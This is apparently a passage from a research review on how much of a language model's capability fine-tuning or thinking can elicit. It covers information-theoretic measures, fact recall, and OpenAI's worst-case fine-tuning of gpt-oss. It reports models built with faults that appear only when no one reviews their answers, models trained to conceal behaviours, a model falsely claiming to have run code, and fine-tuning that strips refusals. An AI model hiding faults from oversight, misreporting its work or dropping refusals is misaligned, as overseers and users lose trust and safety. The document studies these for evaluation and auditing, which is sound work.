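The teaching figures start low because learning a few concepts barely helps with a new question. After ten examples Alice has sent about 28.7 bits, but sending ten new answers with the final model would still take 27.1 bits, a difference of only 1.6 bits. As the model learns more of the concepts, each example contributes more, up to a peak at around 180 examples. By then the examples have covered about 84 of the hundred concepts, and further examples mostly repeat those.

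Eliciting and teaching therefore differ in total EDL, here 3 bits for eliciting and 300 for teaching. They also differ in the curve of EDL per example, which falls from the start when training elicits but may rise before it falls when training teaches.

Donoway and colleagues overstate how much one short answer can convey when they write that a yes/no answer can share a lot of information with the underlying rule even when the answer itself contains little. A particular answer can be very informative. If one rule out of eight predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no", a "yes" provides 3 bits and leaves a single rule. But "no" is far more likely, and the average over both answers is only about 0.54 bits. This average can never exceed 1 bit for yes/no answers, so a model that has to choose among many rules will usually need several such examples, even if it already knows all the rules.

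Real tasks also require the model to learn an output format along with the skill. A model that has to write "The answer is X" learns the phrase quickly, which can make EDL per example fall at first even when the skill is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that holds the answer.

### What happens in real models

*Bits That Count* (2026), the experimental companion to the theory, tested the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced much of the model's best achievable performance.

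In their theory paper, Donoway and colleagues report results for models including Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. EDL per token fell steadily with more data when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when training taught a new one. When they randomly shuffled the correct answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

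They also found a limit on how much information a small fine-tune can absorb. Restricting training to few parameters began to hurt performance at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when the training elicited an existing capability, and at more than 1 bit when it taught a new one. A fine-tune of 10,000 parameters would thus start to lose performance at 100 to 1,000 bits when eliciting and at more than 10,000 when teaching. Donoway and colleagues treat these thresholds as observations, and nobody has yet derived them from theory.

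No list of the task types that training elicits and those it has to teach would hold for every model, as one of the experiments shows. The researchers took a task that showed the signature of teaching and first taught the model a relevant skill, multiplication written with an operator sign. The same task then showed the signature of eliciting, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Arithmetic, reading comprehension or science can therefore be a case of eliciting for one model and of teaching for another. An evaluator cannot assume that the order of difficulty for one model applies to the next without knowing what each has already learned.

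None of the task types that *Bits That Count* names is a long agentic task, in which the model takes many actions with tools. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning would need further work. EDL is also hard to apply to agentic tasks because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. An agent can often reach its goal by many routes, and a model that tends to take a different good route would assign the recorded one a low probability. The result that a few bits can be enough may not hold for agentic tasks, especially since fine-tuning barely moved the cybersecurity scores of gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly released model.

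### Did the fine-tuning put the skill there?

EDL helps answer the objection that the training itself may have created the skill, because it measures how much information the training supplied. Three bits are enough to choose among eight skills the model already has, but teaching it a hundred new facts at 3 bits each would take 300 bits. If the EDL is tiny and the improvement is large, the model must already have had most of what it needed. The multiplication experiment supports this reading, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill beforehand and the EDL changed as expected.

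This answers the simplest form of the objection well, but it leaves a harder case. Suppose a model can multiply and can reverse a string of digits, and a few examples teach it to multiply two numbers and write the product backwards, which it may never have done before. EDL would probably be small, because the examples only have to convey how to combine two existing skills. Whether this is eliciting an old capability or creating a new one is mostly a matter of definition. The distinction hardly matters to an evaluator worried about misuse, since someone with few resources could get the model to do it either way.

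A large EDL is harder to interpret than a small one because EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model and the data. Donoway and colleagues compare two training runs that reach the same final performance, one with a learning rate ten times lower. In the slower run, the model assigns low probability to the correct answers for longer, so the EDL is higher. Poor training can therefore make a latent skill look as if it took a lot of teaching.

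The measure is also an average over all the test questions, so a dangerous skill that few of them test could improve a lot and barely change the average. If training saves 2 bits on one question in twenty and nothing on the rest, the average gain is only 0.1 bits per question. To detect the improvement, an evaluator would have to choose questions that concentrate on that skill.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

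In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to behaviours that a model can show but rarely does. They train a random fraction of the parameters on examples that openly show an unwanted behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and another model grades how strongly the behaviour appears. They divide this grade by the grade the model gets when all its parameters are trained. A model that already has the tendency should need fewer trained parameters to get close to the grade from full training.

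The grade means little without a comparison, because fine-tuning can also teach a model a behaviour it never had. Kane and colleagues therefore built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with its own hidden fault, such as flattering the user's bad reasoning or leaving out obvious dangers. The fault appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each version had a control model, trained on the same user requests but always with good answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, each with 100 answers per model, did not distinguish the faulty models from the controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters did so for all five faults.

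For most of the faults, the difference was largest when the researchers trained 3 to 10% of the parameters. Neither model learned anything when they trained too few, and when they trained all of them, both models learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared. Beyond that range, more effort with the same method brought out more of the behaviour but made the test worse at telling the two models apart.

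The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench, a separate collection of models trained to conceal a behaviour, even though the training examples were only related to the behaviour each model was hiding. Kane and colleagues chose these seven partly because they showed the hidden behaviour clearly compared with the original Qwen3-14B, so they are a favourable sample.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary model, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. A large search by another group had found prompts that trigger these false claims, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, Kane and colleagues recovered 64% of the full effect for the false claims about code and none for the other two behaviours.

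These demonstrations fall short of a finished audit. The method needs examples of the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it would miss a hidden behaviour or raise a false alarm.

One of their comparisons also complicates using parameter counts to judge what a model can do. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model that tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so openly with 5% of the adapter's parameters. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek to a similar degree. Gemma can presumably write Greek on request, so the larger number more likely reflects how far answering in Greek is from its default behavior than a lack of ability.

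## Facts that a model stores but cannot state when asked directly

Recalling a fact seems like the easiest capability to elicit. A question such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" requires no tools or deduction, so we might expect a model either to have the answer or not, however long it thinks. *Thinking* here means any text a model generates before its answer, whether a prompt asks for it or developers trained the model to produce it. A 2024 meta-analysis, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found that written reasoning helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic logic, which fits this expectation.

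Research on newer models shows that direct questions miss many stored facts, and that a modest amount of thinking brings out a large share of them. Testing knowledge with thinking switched off takes less compute, but it can miss these facts. An evaluator who has brought out a model's mathematical skill also can't assume that the model will state the facts it stores.

### One success in two, or four in four

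A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in 13 models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in every model's training data. Each fact connects two things. For example, one from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money connects the band to its bassist, Bobby Paterson, who formed it with three former members of Friends Again.

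To test whether a model *encodes* this fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before Paterson's name. The model had to continue the sentence in one version and answer a question about the missing name in the other. To test whether the model *knows* the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two are reverse questions that ask what band Paterson formed with the three others.

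The model answered each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model counts as encoding a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as knowing it if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off for the encoding tasks, because a model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts. They ran the four questions both with and without thinking.

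A fact that a model stores but cannot state when asked directly resembles the capabilities that Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid in models, except that nobody hid the fact on purpose. A prompt that brings out the fact exists, but an evaluator can write it only with the article that states the fact.

Combining the tests gives five *knowledge profiles*. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes the fact nor answers questions about it correctly. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but does not answer correctly, even with thinking. In direct recall, it encodes the fact and answers correctly without thinking. In recall with thinking, it encodes the fact but needs to think first to answer correctly. In inference without encoding, it does not encode the fact but answers correctly with thinking, perhaps through an educated guess. The table gives the percentage of facts in each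 profile for some of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

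The strongest models encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 26 to 34% of them (25 to 33% according to the paper's introduction). With thinking, they fail to recall 11 or 12%.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since encoding a fact requires only one success in two questions, while knowing it requires four in four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though all the questions were equally hard. GPT-5 answers both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would therefore find that GPT-5 fails on about a sixth of its stored facts instead of about a third.

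In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models directly recall a larger fraction of the facts they encode, rising from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger does not necessarily improve its recall. Of all the facts tested, the share that a model encodes but can't recall directly also rises, from about 14% to 40%, but this is because the larger models encode more facts.

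The facts tested are a favourable sample, because they come from an encyclopedia and Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact if one of its questions was ambiguous. A model may well encode a smaller share of the facts in obscure technical papers.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models fail to recall rare facts more often than popular ones, even when they have stored both. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of about 21 points. In the strongest models, most of the difference between rare and popular facts now arises in retrieval, whereas earlier researchers had mostly attributed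 failures on rare facts to a lack of storage.

Whether a model can state a fact also depends on the direction of the question. The *reversal curse* is the tendency of a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" to fail when asked "What is B?" For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. Of the 13 models tested, 12 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

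The models' disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice with four options. Nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions, not just one as the usual explanation holds, but cannot always produce the answer when asked in reverse.

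Random guessing can't explain this result, because a guesser would get more than half of eight answers right on only about 3% of questions. Eliminating wrong options could explain some of it. For example, the question about Paterson's band mentions three former members of Friends Again and lists Friends Again as one of the wrong options, so a model can discard that option without knowing anything about Paterson. The multiple-choice result is therefore good evidence that the models have some knowledge of the reverse connection, but weaker evidence that they have all of it.

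None of the 104 comparisons between wording close to the article and more conversational wording showed a statistically significant difference in overall score. This suggests that an evaluator who measures effort by the number of prompts tried is unlikely to raise the overall score with another paraphrase. But each comparison covered two wordings and looked at totals, so it could miss individual facts that the model states under one wording but not the other.

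These patterns are evidence for an order of difficulty within factual recall. In the strongest models, rare facts are harder to recall than popular ones, and reverse questions are nearly always harder than direct ones. Thinking narrows both gaps but does not reverse either. It reduces the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2 for GPT-5, and the gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5 for Gemini-3-Pro.

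The order holds on average but is less reliable for single facts. When the larger models failed at least one kind of question about a fact, they failed only the reverse questions in 40 to 50% of cases and both kinds in another 15 to 30%. In the remaining 20 to 45%, they made a Guttman error, failing the direct questions but passing the reverse ones, which are harder on average.

### What thinking recovers

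In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65% of the facts they encode but can't recall directly. It helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gains 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gains 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

Even so, recall does not quite reach the 90% mark that defines elicitation difficulty in this reference. If we take the share of encoded facts as a provisional ceiling, 90% of that ceiling is about 86% of all the facts for GPT-5, which recalls 84% with thinking. For Gemini-3-Pro the threshold is 88.3%, and it recalls 87.7%.

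It isn't obvious why thinking helps, since the facts need no intermediate steps. The model may work out the answer from related facts. For example, it might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking just makes the answers more varied, which would raise the chance that at least one of the eight is right. But that would not explain why the models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently.

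They think it more likely that thinking helps the model find an answer it already stores. Their main evidence is that thinking recovers only 5 to 20% of the facts that a model does not encode. They acknowledge that working out answers would produce part of the same pattern, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it.

Prompting a model to reason works much less well than training it to. Calderon and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, which aren't specially trained to reason, to work step by step. This recovered about a third of the facts that GPT-4.1 had failed to recall, and about a fifth for the largest Gemma model. Gemma models with at least 4 billion parameters also became less consistent. They more often gave at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less often got nearly all eight right. The models with and without special training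 also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training makes the difference.

### A hundred attempts with and without thinking

Perhaps thinking only raises the chance of an answer that the model would eventually have given without it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let the user switch thinking on or off without changing their stored knowledge. The study shares two authors with that of Calderon and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

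The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt, pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%. If the chance is one in 10,000, pass@100 is only about 1%. If thinking only raised the odds of answers that were already fairly likely, scores with and without thinking should converge as k grows.

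Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more at high k than at low k, and the scores with and without thinking did not converge. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. Here "effectively unreachable" means unlikely to appear in 100 attempts, and more attempts might still have found some of these answers.

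SimpleQA-Verified labels about a tenth of its questions as needing several steps or some reasoning. Thinking helped no more on these complex questions than on the simple ones, although the estimates are imprecise because there are so few complex questions. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the data are compatible with no benefit on the complex questions. An evaluator therefore can't decide whether to allow thinking by judging how much reasoning a question seems to need.

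Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one is. A high pass@100 therefore shows that the model can produce the fact, but not that anyone could reliably get it from the model.

### Filler text and self-made hints

Gekhman and colleagues then used Gemini-2.5-Flash to investigate why the thinking text helps. One hypothesis is that its content hardly matters, and that the extra tokens serve as a *computational buffer*, giving the model more computation before it answers. This would work because a language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones.

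To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. On a single attempt, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as who wrote a given book, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

To check whether the model simply works better in thinking mode, whatever the thinking contains, Gekhman and colleagues also ran it in thinking mode with the filler sentence appearing only once. The model did better with the long filler than with the single sentence, which suggests that the additional computation itself helps. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model wrongly answered 2019 without thinking and was also wrong after one filler sentence. After the long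 filler, it correctly answered 2018.

On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose, with small fluctuations, as the filler text grew to 2,048 tokens, and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Choosing the largest budget for both of two capabilities could therefore change which one seems harder to elicit.

When the model had many attempts, no amount of filler matched real thinking. The difference was smaller on a single attempt, where real thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, and filler alone provided most of the improvement. This comparison left out a few dozen questions from each set.

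The content of the thinking also matters. On simple questions, the model rarely reasons step by step and often lists facts related to the topic. Recalling these facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call *factual priming*. They tested it in four steps.

1. They used another model to extract the facts from the thinking text.
2. They removed facts that merely repeated the question.
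3. They removed any statement that gave away the correct answer, or the answer that the model was about to give.
4. They gave the remaining list to the model and had it answer again, with thinking off in one version and with the list in place of its thinking in another.

In both versions, the facts helped more than filler of the same length. With thinking off, a short list of them recovered most of the gain in pass@k. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list worked as well as full thinking and took far fewer tokens. In one case, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without thinking but correctly after receiving its own list of the first nine kings.

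A fact on the list might still hint at the answer by mentioning it in another context. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler. The hints in these experiments came from the model's own memory, not from an evaluator or a search tool.

A model that writes its own hints can write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the thinking text with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all the facts were true, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

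This comparison doesn't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since an attempt that started in the wrong direction may produce both. But the pattern can help in choosing between attempts. Keeping only attempts whose thinking contained facts that were all true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Checking the facts takes a search engine, so the improvement doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

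### Thinking for longer

The title of *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) seems to contradict all this. The study first appeared in September 2025, and its revised version includes experiments up to March 2026. It tests 14 models on 800 factual questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble ordinary web searches, and 824 from FRAMES, which often require combining several facts.

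Zhao and colleagues made the models think for longer by raising the reasoning effort setting on some and the token budget on others. For the rest, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Each answer could therefore be correct, wrong or withheld, and their *hallucination ratio* is the percentage of all questions that a model answered wrongly.

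Longer thinking barely changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost the same accuracy on all three sets. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as the thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues attribute that gain to the smallest budgets cutting the models off before they had finished thinking.

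Wrong answers often became more common with more thinking. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio rose by over 15 points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and the ratio for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, rose by 25 points. Nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's new errors (95%) were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In the two models whose hallucination ratio fell, most of the improvement came from declining to answer more often. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that xAI's Grok-3 mini avoided with more thinking became refusals, and the rest became correct answers.

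Zhao and colleagues also describe something like confirmation bias, in which a model invents details that support its first guess. In one case, gpt-oss-20b suggested that a person received an honour "maybe in 2005", then became fairly sure of it without finding any evidence. As further support, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the thinking text at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. However, the high-effort texts were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens at high effort. The percentages therefore do not show that longer thinking makes the model settle on an error sooner.

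### Turning thinking on is different from lengthening it

The studies mostly don't conflict, because they make different comparisons. Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter thinking with longer thinking. In an appendix, they also compared thinking with no thinking, and got results similar to those of the other two studies. The table gives percentages of SimpleQA questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

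| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Correct among answers given, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8 → 9 |

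For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means a setting with few or no thinking tokens. "On" is a low setting for every model, averaging between about 190 and 620 tokens per question. Nearly all the benefit for GPT-5 came from the first few hundred tokens. Its accuracy doubled with fewer than 500 tokens of thinking. Its F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of given answers that are correct, then stayed at around 52% as its thinking became ten times as long.

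The last column shows that a higher score does not always mean better recall. With thinking on, GPT-5 answered somewhat more questions, and a much larger share of its answers were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from answering 41.7% of the questions to 70.5%, but the share of its answers that were correct hardly changed, so much of its improvement may come from a greater willingness to answer. This problem affects Calderon and colleagues' results less because they exclude refusals from grading. Zhao and colleagues recommend that evaluators report correct, wrong and withheld answers together, so that readers can tell whether recall or willingness to answer has changed.

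Thinking gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B no extra correct answers on SimpleQA, but Gekhman and colleagues found that it gave Qwen3-32B large gains on a corrected version of the same questions. The larger model may have stored more of the facts. The studies also measured performance differently, with Gekhman and colleagues allowing up to 100 attempts.

The studies also differ on whether complex questions benefit more from thinking. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3 points on SimpleQA and by 50.3 points on FRAMES, where questions often combine several facts. The other models, apart from Claude Sonnet 4, also gained more on FRAMES. This limits how far we can extend the finding that complexity predicts the benefit poorly, though it doesn't refute that finding within SimpleQA-Verified. Part of GPT-5's gain on FRAMES comes from declining fewer questions, since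 it declined 75% of them with minimal thinking.

Zhao and colleagues support their title with a theoretical argument. A model that thinks without tools can only process what its parameters already contain, so thinking can't add information about the answer. They use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to turn this into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the trained model contains I bits of information about the right one, then

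probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

A question about someone's birthday has 365 possible answers, so log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model contains 2 bits of information about the date, the probability of error is at least 65%, however much computation it uses to answer. If it contains all 8.5 bits, the right-hand side is below zero, so the formula sets no minimum probability of error.

The argument is sound, but it applies to facts that a model has not stored or has stored only in part. It doesn't establish how much thinking a model needs to retrieve a fact it has stored in full. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that most of the strongest models' errors in recalling Wikipedia facts involve facts they have stored in full. Zhao and colleagues accept the distinction and say that thinking can help when a model has the information but fails to use it.

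A model may thus need to generate reasoning tokens before it can recall a single fact. It usually needs hundreds, perhaps one or two thousand, which is far fewer than a long agentic task takes. None of these studies used the same measure of effort to compare recall with a practical skill in the same model, so recall may still be among the easier capabilities to elicit. But an evaluator can't assume that it is, or that a quiz with thinking switched off tests everything the model has stored.

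### Better recall through training

Training can also help a model recall more facts when it answers directly, without thinking first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to 10,000 questions from each of several datasets. They compared reinforcement learning on the models' own direct answers with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so improvements could not come from learning the tested facts during training.

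Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of about 27% relative to the models' starting accuracy. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, show how much the methods differed.

| Questions | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

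If we take the best result in each row as the provisional ceiling, supervised fine-tuning reaches the 90% mark on PopQA but brings no improvement on Natural Questions and falls short of the mark there. Both are sets of short factual questions, yet the result on one would be a poor predictor of how well fine-tuning works on the other. Factual recall therefore has no single place in an order of elicitation difficulty, even when the model and the method stay the same.

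Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 direct answers to each question before training. Among the test questions that the models at first got wrong, reinforcement learning fixed about 84% of those whose correct answer had appeared at least 65 times in these samples. The share fell to about 52% when the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and to 6 to 13% when it had never appeared. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that the trained models gave on their first attempt. The training seems mostly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers that they could already produce.

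The most useful training questions were those with no correct answer in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. This can be consistent with the result for the password-locked models, where reinforcement learning failed on mathematics because correct solutions almost never appeared. A model that is right once in 500 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 128, and it will still succeed occasionally over a long training run.

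On SimpleQA, none of the training methods helped much. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' very low starting accuracy. The models may also be too small to have stored most of the answers. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters encoded only 64% of the Wikipedia facts, and the facts in SimpleQA are more obscure. Sampling 128 answers can't show whether a fact is very hard to retrieve or was never stored.

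## gpt-oss: fine-tuning that raised biology scores and barely moved cybersecurity scores

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it privately and train it further. A developer can't add safeguards to such a model or revoke access to it after release, and testing only the released version would miss what a determined user could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

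One team trained a large model, gpt-oss, in both biology and cybersecurity using a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*. The training was of the same general kind in both domains, so the results can be compared fairly directly. The model improved on several biology tests but hardly at all in cybersecurity.

### The assumed attacker and the comparisons

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. The team used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods and ran the model at its highest reasoning setting.

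One part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. The other gave it practice in either biology or cybersecurity, with a web browser for both and a command line for cybersecurity.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team did not fine-tune these three, so its results underestimate how capable an attacker could make them.

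### Biology: large gains on written questions, but protocol debugging stays below experts

The team used four main biology tests. The last column compares the fine-tuned model with human experts.

| Test | What the model must do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers to questions about biological risk | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below |
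| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below |

The 80% expert score comes from taking the most common answer among the experts, while the 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on the multiple-choice test, every model did better than an expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%.

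The clearest gain was on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned model scored above the experts. Wallace and colleagues report substantial improvement on many of the biology tests during training.

Finding mistakes in protocols was more difficult. Early experiments had shown that the model trailed the experts most on this task, so the team added training exercises designed for it. The model still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. Within biology, the same model trained with the same method scored above the experts on one test and below them on another, so success on one task would have been a poor guide to the next.

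The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on three of the four tests. On the multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues found it one point ahead, while the model card reports o3 ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also reports gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model. This disagreement matters little, because Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss than the one in the model card, and some of the confidence intervals are several points wide.

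SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with the team. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting on the multiple-choice test, but it brought no further improvement. In majority voting, the model answers each question several times and its most common answer counts. This corrects occasional slips, but not errors the model makes consistently. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and one particular wrong option 45% of the time, more votes make the wrong option more likely to win.

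The low protocol scores might instead reflect knowledge that the model never acquired. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models reached similar biology scores. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

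That comparison doesn't show what would happen if an attacker restored the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and Wallace and colleagues accept that this could raise the scores. A study cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that filtering hazardous biology text made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject through fine-tuning than later safety training did.

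### Cybersecurity: small changes and a long row of zeros

Most of the cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant has to find hidden text by analysing or breaking into a program. The team trained the model on 264 challenges, including those at high-school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where the model must take a series of steps to reach a goal. They had no human scores for comparison but expected a professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

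On the professional challenges, training seemed to raise the score slightly, but the change was within the confidence intervals. Every version of gpt-oss scored slightly below o3. The fine-tuned model was 3 percentage points behind, according to the model card.

These scores are pass@12, which OpenAI estimated from 16 attempts per challenge. Pass@12 can barely change even when a model improves. A model that solves a challenge on 30% of its attempts already has a pass@12 of 98.6%, so doubling its success rate would hardly change the score. Improving from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 would raise pass@12 only from about 1% to 11%. The flat score is therefore good evidence that training did not enable the model to solve many new challenges, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on reliability.

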